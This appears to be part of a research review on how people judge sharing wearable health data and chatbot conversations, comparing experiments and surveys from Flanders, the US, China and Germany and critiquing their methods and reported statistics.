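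People may still share a norm even if they differ in how harshly they rate everything, since they could all agree that research is a better reason than advertising. But the model assumes a change of purpose shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount, so its estimates can't show how many people would rank the purposes differently. Bourgeus and colleagues could find out by counting the respondents who rated advertising at least as highly as research.

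They report that their model left almost no variation between scenarios unexplained, and infer that other features of the scenarios probably mattered little. That inference is too strong, because the model already had a term for every combination of details, which left nothing for the wording or anything else to explain.

### Why heart-disease risk seemed easier to share

Across senders and purposes, the average scores were 4.15 for the risk of heart disease, 3.84 for weight and 3.58 for location. Most people would probably have guessed the opposite order, which Nissenbaum's example of the insurer that predicts heart conditions also suggests.

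Bourgeus and colleagues offer two explanations. A risk may never come true, whereas weight and location are facts about the present, and people tend to discount uncertain future harms. Respondents may also have thought that discovering heart disease was worth some loss of privacy.

The second explanation fits research and new functions, which might help someone with a weak heart. It is less convincing for advertising, where heart-disease risk also scored highest, though by a smaller margin. Contextual integrity suggests that people may instead have considered whether the information suited the purpose. Heart researchers have an obvious use for data on heart risk, but much less use for a record of where someone went on Saturday. That would explain why a good purpose helped location least. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the respondents for their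 reasons.

The results also don't establish that people accept inferences, because the scenario mentioned the user's risk of heart disease without explaining that a company might have worked it out from her pulse and step counts. Any respondents who assumed the figure came from their doctor were not judging a company's inference. No scenario mentioned sleep, steps or heart rate, the data people most often connect to an assistant.

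### Who receives the reading, and whether it is good news

Bourgeus and colleagues made the wearable's app the recipient in every scenario, but their scenario template does not name the app. Respondents may have pictured a university when they read "research" and an advertising firm when they read about advertisements. Part of the large effect of purpose may therefore come from who respondents imagined would receive the data.

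An earlier experiment suggests how large such an effect could be. In the Clemson University doctoral dissertation *Interaction Techniques for In-the-Moment Privacy Control Over Data Generated by Wearable Technologies*, Lowens (2021) presented invented readings to 29 people through an Apple Watch and headphones, such as a message that they had missed their sleep goal. The experimenter then asked whether they would share this with a health-care provider, family and friends, their employer or their broader social network, meaning online contacts they might not know personally. Each person answered 12 such questions, and they agreed to share only 29% of the time.

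The odds of sharing a reading were about 24 times as high for a health-care provider, and 6.6 times as high for family and friends, as for online contacts in the broader social network. Someone with a 10% chance of sharing a reading with online contacts would thus have a 42% chance of sharing it with family and friends and a 72% chance of sharing it with a provider. Participants were about as reluctant to share with employers as with online contacts, and 69% would tell their employer nothing. Seven of the 29 participants would not share any reading with a provider.

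Lowens also varied whether the reading was good or bad. The odds of sharing a good reading, such as a sleep goal met, were 2.6 times those of sharing a bad one. Survey questions about "sleep data" in general can't show this difference, which matters for the woman who wants to know why she is tired, because she needs to share her bad nights. Participants seemed about as willing to share bad readings as good ones with doctors, but the test of whether the effect depended on the recipient was not significant, and 29 people are too few to be sure. The finding applies more clearly to her running partner, with whom she might share a training plan but not her bad nights.

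The type of data (activity, sleep, food, or bodily signs such as blood pressure) had no significant effect. This conflicts with the Flemish result less than it seems to, because the two experiments used different kinds of data and Lowens had only about 350 answers. Lowens also recruited the participants on a university campus, and most were under 35. The size of the recipient effect is uncertain for the same reasons, though its direction is hard to doubt.

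### Letting people choose which readings to share

A real consent screen also determines how finely people can choose what to share. *Fitness Tracker Information and Privacy Management* (Abdelhamid, 2021) tested the effect of this choice on 270 owners of fitness trackers, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey software randomly assigned 137 of them to a scenario where they could choose which information to share and with whom. For the other 133, the only sharing option was to give all their information to all their health-care providers. Those who could choose were more willing to share, with a path coefficient of 0.36. If that figure is standardised, as such figures usually are, the groups differed by a substantial amount, about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

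Abdelhamid found a stronger link between expected benefits and willingness to share (coefficient 0.53), and a weaker, negative link for perceived risk (−0.17). Trust in the system had no significant effect. These figures are weaker evidence of causation because the experiment randomly assigned who got the detailed controls, but not who expected benefits. Abdelhamid also concludes that detailed controls make sharing feel less risky, but the experiment didn't test that, since participants rated the risk before learning which kind of control they would have.

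Detailed controls could raise the number of people who share something but reduce how much each of them shares. Someone who can withhold her sleep records may agree to share her step counts, but refuse if she has to share everything or nothing. Abdelhamid measured only intentions, in a sample that was 78% male, so the study doesn't show whether such controls would increase the total amount of data shared.

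Adding detail to a screen that already offers a choice may achieve less. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, had seven heart patients try two consent screens. One listed recipients and purposes on a single page, and the other let patients choose which data went to which recipients over several pages. Willingness to share averaged exactly 5 out of 7 with both. In interviews, most of the patients preferred the longer version, although they also wanted less effort. With seven people, the ratings could have revealed only a very large difference, so the study is more a reason for caution about Abdelhamid's result than evidence against it.

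The location of the controls seems to matter little. In another of Lowens's experiments, 296 wearable owners tried mock-ups with privacy controls either on the watch or away from it. They rated the controls on the watch slightly easier to use (6.44 versus 6.27 out of 7), but felt no more in control and no less afraid of oversharing with them.

### Should accepted sharing happen automatically?

Bourgeus and colleagues propose that software handle uncontroversial data requests, so that users don't have to approve every transfer their watch makes and can focus on the few decisions that need their attention. The software would compare each request with what most people accept and with the user's own preferences. If a request matched, such as one for anonymised health data for public health research, the software would allow it with little or no involvement from the user. It would block requests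 that depart from the norm, such as those for location data for targeted advertising, or ask the user about them.

There is a good case for automatic refusal. All six advertising scenarios scored well below the midpoint. A mistaken refusal does little harm because the user can still say yes later, while shared data is much harder to recover. This difference would matter just as much for an AI assistant's default settings.

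The same experiment gives much weaker support for automatic approval. Automation lets the device decide instead of the user, which respondents liked less. Research use of location data then scores 3.93, slightly on the inappropriate side. Research use of heart-disease risk scores 4.73, but even with that average, many people could object. The scenarios also didn't include anonymising the data, so Bourgeus and colleagues didn't test the example they use to illustrate safe automation. They also note that norms vary between cultures and shift with events such as a pandemic, so a rule based on Flemish ratings might not suit people elsewhere.

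Pakianathan and colleagues suggest setting defaults by how much the user trusts each recipient. The patients in their study were content with shortcuts for doctors and researchers but wanted detailed control over sharing with insurers and policymakers. One patient called health data a "gold mine for insurance". An advantage of these defaults is that they would reflect each user's own trust instead of an average. The system would still need to ask users whom they trust, because a default that assumed everyone trusts doctors would have been wrong for the seven people in Lowens's experiment who refused to share any data with doctors.

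### An assistant as the recipient

None of these experiments asked people to judge sharing wearable data with a general AI assistant. The Flemish one comes closest to the question of reuse, since developing new functions somewhat resembles improving a language model with users' conversations. But better watch functions benefit wearers fairly directly, while a general model has many other uses, so respondents might well rate the two differently. Respondents also rated hypothetical transfers, and Bourgeus and colleagues warn that people's ratings may not match what they do with their own data.

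A newer study, *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did include an assistant as a recipient. Over three days, 80 adults aged 65 to 80 talked to a voice assistant called ARC about topics such as memory, exercise and mood. They also rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of their data, from 1 to 7. For wearable data on sleep, steps and activities, the average rating was 5.50 for ARC using the data to personalise support, 5.60 for sharing it with clinicians through ARC, and 5.25 for sharing it with care partners, such as a relative or home aide. The standard deviations were between about 1.4 and 1.8 points, so the 0.1-point gap between the assistant and clinicians is negligible.

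These older adults seem to have been about as comfortable with an assistant using their wearable data as with a clinician seeing it. However, they rated clinicians and care partners on the second day and the assistant on the third, after more conversations with it, so familiarity may have raised the assistant's score. Viranda and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the differences to the recipient alone. The sample also leaned towards people at ease with the technology, as 89% had already used ChatGPT and all 80 had completed the three days.

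These ratings were also hypothetical, because ARC never received any wearable data. The researchers had told participants that only the research team could access what they shared, and that it would be used only to support them. The ratings therefore reflect how people judge an assistant reading their data to help them. They don't cover a company storing the data or training models on it, which experiments with chatbots come closer to testing.

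## Experiments on privacy with chatbots

Experiments on chatbots have tested how people judge having what they share stored, used to improve a service or train models, and passed to other organisations. These experiments involve conversations rather than watch readings, so the results apply only indirectly to the woman who connects 14 nights of sleep data to ChatGPT. One American experiment also contradicts the Flemish wearable experiment on the basic question of whether people care what others use their data for.

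### Nine thousand ratings of shared conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each person read 30 scenarios in which another organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its country, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user knew about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details.

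These details can combine in 10,080 ways, so the experiment could estimate the average effect of each detail but not how people judged any particular combination.

Respondents rated each scenario from 0 to 100 on how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, with 50 as neutral. Appropriateness averaged 37.6 and concern 67.3. The researchers fitted a linear mixed model, which estimates how many points each change from a baseline scenario adds to or subtracts from a rating, while allowing for people who rate everything high or low.

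In the baseline scenario, an American hospital received all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The scenario scored only 41.4 for appropriateness, even though it included every available protection, which meant asking for consent in advance, keeping the user anonymous and removing identifying details. The table shows how much some changes to the scenario moved that score, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

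| Change from the baseline | Points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| User not told about the collection | −4.2 | −5.6 to −2.7 |
| User told, but not asked for consent | −0.4 | −1.8 to 1.0 |
| Identifying details kept | −2.0 | −3.2 to −0.9 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | −2.5 to −0.2 |
| Purpose: personalised advertising | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.6 |
| Purpose: training future AI models | −0.4 | −2.7 to 1.9 |
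| Recipient: an insurance company | +0.3 | −1.9 to 2.5 |
| Recipient: a big tech company | +1.3 | −0.8 to 3.4 |
| Content: health conversations only | −0.4 | −2.1 to 1.2 |

Tran and colleagues found that only the protections had a detectable effect on people's judgments. Recipient, purpose, content and country had none, although the researchers had expected insurers and tech companies to alarm people more than hospitals did. They conclude that people judge the sharing of chats mainly by its transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information is shared.

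The protections had little effect on ratings either. Removing them all lowers the predicted appropriateness rating from 41.4 to 33.8 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 7.5 points, compared with a standard deviation of 31 for individual ratings. Differences between people mattered at least as much. In a further analysis, each extra point of concern about ChatGPT's privacy, also rated out of 100, went with an appropriateness rating about 0.2 points lower, so the predicted ratings of two people 40 points apart in concern would differ by about 8 points.

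The researchers also stress the value of asking for consent, but their figures suggest that notice matters more. Users who were told about the collection rated it almost the same as users who were asked in advance, and ratings dropped when nobody told them. This may be because the scenario said that someone had asked for the user's consent, not that the user had agreed. A person who imagined refusing would be unlikely to find the sharing more appropriate just because someone had asked.

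### Misprints in the results

Some of the printed statistics can't be right, and the version that Tran and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025 repeats them. For users who knew about the data collection but weren't asked for consent, the table gives a *t* value of −5.42. A *t* value is an estimate divided by its standard error, which here is about −0.5. The printed *p* value of 0.60 fits −0.5, so the −5.42 looks like a typing error that doesn't affect the conclusion.

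The error for anonymity matters more. Its *t* value of −2.36 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.02, not the printed "<.001". The model includes 23 comparisons, and about one of them would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so the effect of anonymity is the least certain of the three. The effects of notice and of removing identifying details would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

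The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union are exact copies of those for a big tech company and a university computer scientist, so they can't be used to judge the effect of country. The concern figures are not copied, and they show that a Chinese recipient raised concern by only 0.8 points more than an American one, which is within the margin of error. The finding that country made no difference is therefore based only on the concern ratings.

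### Access to a whole device

The same survey asked how willing people would be to give chatbots access to other data in exchange for more personalised responses. Willingness averaged 62.9 out of 100 for chat history, 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for email. When the survey offered a subscription worth $200 a month instead of personalised responses, willingness to give device access rose only to 26.7.

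The 21.4 figure describes willingness to give ChatGPT access to a device, and shouldn't be read as willingness to connect a wearable. A device holds photographs, messages and banking apps, and someone who refuses to open all of that to a chatbot might still send it two weeks of sleep times. Among the older adults in Viranda and colleagues' study, 54% of whom regularly used a smartwatch, comfort with ARC using wearable data was equivalent to 75 on a 100-point scale. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because these participants differed in age from the ChatGPT users and comfort isn't the same as willingness. But the size of the gap suggests that asking about "device access" is a poor substitute for asking about sleep, steps and heart rate.

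Most of the ChatGPT users (82%) also called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. This is an example of the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say about privacy and what they disclose.

### A health chatbot in China

People rating scenarios may never have consulted a chatbot about their health. For *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore built one on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and had people in China use it before answering any of the study's questions. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an experienced and trustworthy health professional and to ask for more details when a question concerned the user's own health. Participants could ask it up to ten questions and spent an average of 2.4 minutes doing so.

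The study ran for two weeks, starting in March 2024, and produced 846 usable responses. The researchers recruited participants through chat groups and social media. In the sample, 79% were under 35, and 54% had studied or worked in information technology.

Afterwards, 73% of participants said they had given the chatbot basic information such as their age, mostly to get more personal advice. Two-thirds thought the conversation was unlikely to have compromised their privacy, and only 4% complained that the chatbot asked for too much. In the same questionnaire, 88% said they were concerned about health privacy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the popularity of chatbots overshadows people's concerns.

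The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Giving one's age in a two-minute research conversation is a small disclosure, and people who do it can still care a good deal about the privacy of their medical records. The researchers also linked to OpenAI's privacy terms but deliberately didn't say that OpenAI might review the conversations or train models on them. Many participants may have trusted the chatbot because they didn't know this.

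Of the 654 people who would use a reliable health chatbot in future, 39% chose privacy as a reason, because they wouldn't have to tell anyone. They seem to have been thinking of privacy from a doctor or relative, not from the company behind the chatbot. Someone who sees ChatGPT as a way to avoid discussing her insomnia with another person may likewise feel that connecting her ring to it protects her privacy.

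### Who may see a health consultation

Participants then rated information flows from a health consultation, in which the user was both the sender and the subject of the information. Liu and colleagues combined four types of information with four recipients and a range of conditions to make 144 flows. Each participant rated a small set of these on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), and each flow received at least 40 ratings.

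| Recipient | Average score | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 0.78 | 68% | 18% |
| Family members | 0.68 | 64% | 22% |
| Government agencies | 0.40 | 55% | 25% |
| Companies that provide the language model | 0.21 | 49% | 31% |

The recipient clearly mattered. When the scenario stated no condition, the model companies scored below zero for every type of information. The type of information made no significant difference, with averages ranging from 0.37 for mental health to 0.47 for medical information.

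Acceptance also depended on the conditions of sharing. Passing the information on to others lowered acceptance in all 16 combinations of recipient and information, and storing it made a significant difference in 11. With the user's consent, 88% of ratings were favourable, compared with 71% if the sharing complied with data-protection rules. Using the information for academic research, public health surveys or service improvement made no significant difference compared with stating no condition.

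Those answers are somewhat inconsistent, because participants minded storage but not service improvement, and a company can't use people's consultations to improve its service without storing them for a while. Presumably they reacted differently because "will be stored" suggests a risk and no benefit, while "service improvement" sounds useful and doesn't mention storage. An assistant's maker could raise approval of the same practice by calling it "service improvement", so researchers should test both wordings.

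The order of the questions probably inflated the ratings. Consent came first in the list of conditions, and 74% of participants said they kept assuming it when they judged the other conditions. Their ratings averaged 0.57, compared with 0.35 among those who judged each condition separately. Much of the apparent tolerance for research and service improvement may therefore depend on the assumption that users had given permission.

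Liu and colleagues also describe privacy "illusions". People who claimed to understand health privacy accepted more sharing (0.66) than people who didn't (0.34), and so did people who said they would check the chatbot's advice. The researchers warn that such people may overestimate how careful they are. But participants who would follow the advice and those who would use a chatbot again also gave higher ratings. Some people tend to pick the favourable end of any scale, which would produce the same pattern without any illusion.

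### Did purpose stop mattering?

Rescaled to 100 points, the Flemish ratings were 18 points higher for developing new functions than for advertising, and 24 points higher for research than for advertising. In the American experiment, improving people's experience with AI scored 0.7 points higher than advertising.

Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the American estimate, based on 9,000 ratings, was precise enough to rule out a penalty for advertising of much more than 3 points. The Chinese study also found no significant difference between purposes, but it gives the American result little support, because the purposes it tested were all fairly benign and didn't include advertising. People in Flanders also rated new functions and research similarly, but they disliked advertising.

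Participants in Tran and colleagues' survey distinguished between uses of their chat history. Before the scenarios, the survey asked them how willing they would be to let others use it for various purposes. Willingness was 47.7 for improving search results and 46.9 for product recommendations, but 32.6 for moderating their social media feeds and 26.6 for making their posts more popular. This counts against the idea that people care about purpose when a company has their weight, but consider their conversations too personal for any purpose to justify sharing them. However, the questions measured willingness, not appropriateness, and the recipients differed too, since a search engine is not a social network.

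Viranda and colleagues' results also make it doubtful that the kind of data is responsible. Their participants were about equally comfortable with ARC using their chat history (5.59 out of 7) and their wearable data (5.50). They were less comfortable with it using their voice recordings (5.21) and the memories they had shared in conversation (5.04). Since the purpose was always personalised support, the study can't show whether advertising would have lowered the scores for one kind of data more than another.

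In Flanders, the wearable's own app received the data. In the American scenarios, the conversations had always gone to another organisation, which is the condition that the Chinese participants objected to most consistently. People may reject such a transfer before they consider the reason for it. This probably explains some of the low ratings in the American study. It explains less well why the ratings varied so little with the purpose, because an average of 37.6 left room for advertising to score lower.

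**General distrust.** Respondents mostly doubted that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100. If they didn't believe that a tech company would stick to "studying the risks of AI", they would learn little from the stated purpose. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found low awareness of privacy policies among 267 American chatbot users, so many people may have no firm idea of what companies do with chats and assume the worst. But the claim that software had removed identifying details raised the ratings a little, and respondents that suspicious should have doubted it too.

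Differences between the samples seem unlikely to explain the Americans' indifference to advertising, especially since they distinguished between purposes when asked directly. The Flemish sample matched the adult population in age and gender, while the American one consisted of ChatGPT users with an average age of 36. The Chinese participants were also young and used to technology, but they responded strongly to the recipient, scoring healthcare providers about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale than companies that provide language models. In the American study, a hospital scored slightly below a big tech company.

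The most likely cause seems to be the format of the American scenarios, which may have had too many details. They varied seven details, compared with three in the Flemish scenarios, in a text of nearly 60 words that respondents read 30 times with small changes. The details always appeared in the same order, with recipient, country and purpose together in the first sentence, and notice, anonymity and identifying details in separate sentences at the end. Only these last three had a detectable effect, so their position in the text could explain the finding equally as well as any theory of privacy.

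The researchers' pilot tests add to the suspicion that some participants skimmed the scenarios. When the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each scenario, the survey took noticeably longer and participants liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule. Reading 60 words takes about 15 seconds at an ordinary speed, so a five-second minimum should slow down only people who are skimming. The researchers discarded anyone who finished the survey in under nine minutes, but the median respondent took 17.5 minutes for 60 ratings and four other sets of questions.

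Combining recipients and purposes at random may also have concealed some effects. A charitable foundation might receive someone's legal questions to fight terrorism, or a hospital might receive them to personalise advertising. Contextual integrity predicts that people judge whether a purpose suits a recipient. Assessing mental health could seem reasonable for a hospital and alarming for an insurer, and averaging over both would make it appear that neither the recipient nor the purpose matters. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate these more complex flows.

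The Flemish experiment may have exaggerated the effect of purpose, because so few details changed that respondents could easily see what it was testing. Real consent screens probably fall between the two experiments. They resemble the Flemish one when a person reads "we may use this for advertising" on its own line, and are closer to the American one when the person scrolls past it in a long notice.

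### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by testing both formats on the same population. They would randomly assign people to judge the sharing of either 14 nights of sleep data or two weeks of conversations, in scenarios with either three details or seven. Every group would see the same four purposes: answering the user's question, improving the model, health research and advertising. The order of the details would vary from person to person.

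| If this explains the conflict | Purpose should matter |
|---|---|
| Too many details | In short scenarios, for both kinds of data |
| Conversations differ from sensor data | For sleep data, in short and long scenarios |
| Position in the text | More when it comes last than when it comes first |
| Passing data on | When the assistant's own company uses the data, but not when an outsider does |
| General distrust | Among people who trust the company, but not among the rest |

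Testing the effect of passing data on would require more groups, but the rest of the experiment needs only four, and 300 people in each should be enough. With 300 people and eight purposes, Tran and colleagues estimated the effect of each purpose to within about 2 points, so a comparison between two groups of that size should reliably reveal a difference of 5 points. The Flemish and American results differ by about 18 points. After a few scenarios, the survey could also ask what the recipient wanted the data for, because a finding of no difference would mean little if half the respondents couldn't say.

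Adding requests for unnecessary data would bring the test closer to how assistants work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study that could serve as a model. People trained an imagined personal assistant by making 20 permission decisions, and in five of them the assistant asked for data that the task didn't need. A wearable version could have the assistant request six weeks of heart rate data to answer a question about last night's sleep. If people approve that as readily as a request for the sleep data alone, they are probably judging the purpose without considering whether the data serves it.

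Having language models answer surveys in place of people could save researchers money. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested how well this works using data from 1,000 real people in five studies, including the American and Chinese ones. They gave nine models each person's self-reported experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, along with age and other background where the studies had released it. The models then predicted the person's answers about sharing data. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the answer exactly on a short scale or came within 15 points on a 100-point scale.

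The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted people's answers correctly 40.4% of the time. Larger models and more reasoning barely improved accuracy, and people with the most experience of AI were the hardest to predict. Stated attitudes to privacy were often not the most useful information about a person, which counts somewhat against the idea that general distrust drives the ratings. A model that gets most individual answers wrong might still predict a group's average correctly, but it would have learned from existing studies, whose findings about purpose conflict.

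## Surveys and interviews with people who wear the devices

Surveys of wearers cover data people already have and what they have done with it, whereas most of the experiments used invented readings or imagined transfers. Health researchers ran most of these surveys, so the recipient is usually a doctor, and the questions are much less specific than the experimental scenarios.

### More wearers, less willingness

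Researchers at Yale School of Medicine compared American national surveys from 2020, 2022 and 2024, with 17,395 participants in all. According to Android Authority's *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (2026), wearable use rose from 30.2% in 2020 to 41.1% in 2024, while willingness to share the data with clinicians fell from 81.3% to 73.4%. The proportion who had shared device data with a doctor rose from 14.2% to 19.2%, and almost all of that increase came by 2022.

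Willingness could have fallen without anyone changing their mind if the people who bought wearables after 2020 were less willing to share their data than those who already had one. If only wearers answered the question about willingness, the share of all adults who both wore a device and would share its data grew from about 25% to 30%.

Rock Health's surveys also don't suggest that people are growing more relaxed about sharing health data as wearables become ordinary. The company, which invests in and advises digital-health companies, regularly surveys about 8,000 Americans on who they would share their health data with. In 2020, 72% would share it with their physician, 25% with a health technology company and 11% with a technology company, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Consumers most willing to share health data with physician and family*. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare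 of care* reports December 2025 figures separately for people who do and don't use AI chatbots for health information. Combining the two groups gives about 66%, 15% and 8%. The wording may have changed between the surveys, and the 2025 question covered medical records and genetic information as well as physical activity.

Android Authority adds in its headline that "almost nobody is doing it", which may go too far. The article gives 19.2% as a share of participants without making clear whether that means all adults or only wearers. If it means all adults, as many as 47% of wearers could have shared their data, or fewer if some of the sharers used other devices. Broader questions also produce higher rates. In Rock Health's *What's your score?*, 59% of wearable owners had discussed their data with a health-care provider at least once, though someone can discuss a bad sleep score without sharing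 any data.

Another 20% of owners wanted to discuss their data with a clinician but hadn't yet. Experts told Rock Health that many health systems have not switched on the links that import data from Apple's and Google's health stores. People approve of sharing but don't do it, which reverses the usual attitude-behaviour gap. Often this is perhaps because nobody has asked them or there is no easy way to share. A connector removes most of that difficulty, so low rates of sharing with doctors don't reliably predict how many people will connect an assistant.

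### Willing and worried

For *User Experiences and Attitudes Toward Sharing Wearable Activity Tracker Data* (2025), Szeto, Maher and colleagues surveyed 447 current and former users of activity trackers between February and May 2023. They recruited through Facebook and Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded another 366 responses as probable bots or duplicates. Of the 447, 60% lived in the United States and 27% in Australia, and 84% were under 45.

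Respondents answered yes or no to the questions about sharing and could explain their answers. Of the 413 people who answered the question about willingness, 94% said they would share their data with a health-care provider, a term that included physiotherapists and exercise specialists. In answer to other questions, 43% said they had already shared data directly and 26% had concerns about doing so. At least 57 of the 116 people with concerns, or about half, must also have said they were willing to share.

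The paper's abstract lists privacy as the most common concern, "cited by 10% of participants", but the results section reports 10 people, or about 2% of the sample. The paper gives reasons for only 16 of the 116 people with concerns: privacy for 10, accuracy for 5 and lack of benefit for 1. The study therefore can't establish what worried the other 100.

A respondent who answers "privacy" may be worried about hackers, about a doctor passing the readings to an insurer, or about the doctor finding out how little they exercise. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others.

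People with two or more chronic conditions had about three times the odds of having concerns as people with no chronic conditions. They also had nearly twice the odds of having shared their data. Szeto and colleagues made many comparisons and urge caution about the results. They suggest that people who have shared data with doctors have had more chances to think about the risks. People with a diagnosis may also have more to lose if their data reaches the wrong people. In either case, a survey of mostly healthy wearers would underestimate the worries of the people with the most reason to consult an assistant.

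### Friends before doctors

In the National Cancer Institute's 2019 survey, 82% of 1,300 wearers said they would share their data with a health-care provider, and 70% said they would share it with family or friends (Rising, Gaysynsky and colleagues, 2021, *Willingness to Share Data From Wearable Health and Activity Trackers*). Age, income and education made no significant difference to either answer.

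People who were active for at least 150 minutes a week had twice the odds of being willing to share with a provider, and 1.7 times the odds of being willing to share with family or friends. This fits Lowens's finding that people share good readings more readily than bad ones, since active people have more good readings to share. It's only a correlation, though, and active people may also find the data more interesting.

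German runners ranked the recipients differently from respondents in the American surveys. *Technology Adoption, Motivational Aspects, and Privacy Concerns of Wearables* (Wiesner, Zowalla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of people collecting their race numbers in Heilbronn in May 2017. The 617 who used a device or running app chose from a list everyone they would voluntarily share their training data with. The table compares the results.

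| Recipient | German runners, training data | US wearers, wearable data | US adults, health data (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 52% | 70%, with family | – |
| Family | 43% | 70%, with friends | 52% |
| Doctor | 32% | 82% | 72% |
| Research | 14% | – | 35% |
| Health insurer | 12% | – | 53% |
| Fitness platform or technology company | 12% | – | 11% |
| Employer | 1% | – | 15% |

The runners' percentages are lower partly because of the format. People ticking names on a list are likely to choose those they would like to tell, whereas it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical request from a doctor. The order of the recipients is more informative than the percentages. A half-marathon time will interest a friend but may be of no use to a doctor. Insurers ranked second in the American survey, perhaps because they already see medical information when they pay claims. Contextual integrity can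 explain both patterns, but only after the fact.

The recipient and purpose also matter in a larger body of research. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* (Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 studies with 228,501 participants. People were generally more willing to share data for their own care than for secondary uses, whatever the type of data. Only 17 of the studies concerned data that people generate themselves, for example with sensors. The review excluded studies that dealt only with sharing among friends and family, so it can't be used to check whether other wearers also prefer to share with friends, as the runners did.

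Wiesner and colleagues also asked the runners about companies such as device makers and insurers sharing their data without consent. This worried 35% of them, while 42% were not concerned and 17% said it didn't matter. Yet only 12% had picked insurers as a recipient for their data, and 7% had picked "everybody". At least two in five runners therefore had no wish to give their data to an insurer but weren't bothered by companies sharing it without asking. People who decline to share their data evidently don't always object to others sharing it, so a survey that measures only willingness can't show how many people object.

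Surveys of wearers also leave out people who were put off by tracking entirely. Wiesner and colleagues interviewed 228 runners without a device, and 68% said they preferred to trust their own body. Only 12 people gave lack of trust as a reason. These answers are weak evidence of how often privacy keeps people from buying a watch, because the list of answers didn't include privacy and runners are hardly typical of people who avoid fitness trackers. Wearers have already accepted that a company will record their pulse, so their answers probably overstate how willing everyone else would be to share health data.

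### Why some wearers call the data harmless

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasoning. For *User Acceptance of Wrist-Worn Activity Trackers Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Puri, Kim and colleagues (2017) lent 20 Canadians aged 55 to 84 two different wristbands for three weeks each, then interviewed four of them. These four did not regard their steps, sleep or heart rate as private. Paula, 84, didn't want anyone getting into her bank account, but didn't mind people knowing "how I live or what I do". Francine, 65, was content to have her readings stored under her name because her doctor's computer already held so much about her.

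Both women compared the readings with something more sensitive, and by that standard a step count looks harmless. The comparison is weaker when the records cover a long period or go to someone who could act on them. Francine's example also depends on who holds the data, because she trusted the medical system that had her records.

Four people are too few to represent older adults in general, and only one of the 20 had used a commercial tracker before the study. Among the German runners, concern about companies sharing data *rose* with age, from 26% of 16-to-29-year-olds to 46% of those in their fifties.

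In *Self-monitoring of health*, Weinberger, Baumann and Maia (2025) interviewed 21 German users of wearables and health apps for up to an hour each. Most had been to university and were comfortable with technology. All considered data privacy relevant, but 20 had only skimmed the privacy information or not read it at all.

Some participants trusted that their data was protected without knowing how it was handled. One man said he had no idea where his data went, but reasoned that "it's such a big company, they have good rules". Another participant assumed that European law protected users, then added that "nobody really knows". This trust might extend to a large AI company, although participants particularly doubted that international companies, including American ones, complied with European data-protection law.

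Others thought it was too late to worry. One woman said her watch made no difference because "they already have all our data anyway". Weinberger and colleagues also describe a "nothing to hide" attitude, but people with that attitude expect no harm from disclosure, whereas this woman seems to have thought that any harm was already done. Her argument is reasonable for a company that already has the data but weaker for a new recipient. OpenAI, for example, doesn't have the overnight data from a user's ring until the user connects it.

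People sometimes accepted the maker's access to their data without approving of it. One woman wanted to use her app without uploading anything, but the company required uploads for access to all the features. Her continued use would look like consent in the company's records, but her interview revealed that she put up with the uploading because she liked the product.

### Insurers, researchers and brain readings

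Participants were most uneasy about insurers. One man said he would not give his insurer the data even for a bonus, because people could use financial incentives to monitor others. Several participants worried that voluntary schemes would become half-compulsory, or would penalise people who were poor or ill. Like one of the Fitbit interviewees, they considered the effects on everyone, not just themselves. But about a third of participants viewed rewards for healthy behaviour positively, and one already sent his step counts to his insurer.

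Most participants would give data to health researchers, and all opposed military use. In the questionnaire before the interviews, 20 of the 21 said their willingness to share for research depended on its purpose. Six also said they would share unconditionally, which seems to contradict that answer. Choices among three kinds of consent add up to 23, more than the number of participants, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Ten people chose consent to a single, clearly described study, the most popular option, and six chose consent to any future research.

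Weinberger and colleagues conclude that participants cared less about the type of data than about who would use it and why. They even state that participants did not distinguish step counts from a headband's readings of brain activity. Their own interviews contradict this. One woman said that "tracking brain activity is different from tracking pulse", and another participant wanted brain data to stay with her and not reach her insurer. The type of information mattered to at least some people, even if they viewed steps and sleep alike. A survey that asks about "wearable data" as a whole can't detect such distinctions.

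### Whether wearers know what the readings reveal

People who call step and sleep data harmless may have considered the risks, or they may not know what someone could infer from the data. Puri and colleagues suspect that their participants didn't understand the risks, but their questionnaire supports this only indirectly. People who reported more concern about privacy were, if anything, more likely to want to keep using the wristband (a correlation of about 0.4). Puri and colleagues suggest that the benefits outweighed the concern. Another possibility is that people who liked the band thought harder about where its data went. The figures come from only 20 people, who each answered twice.

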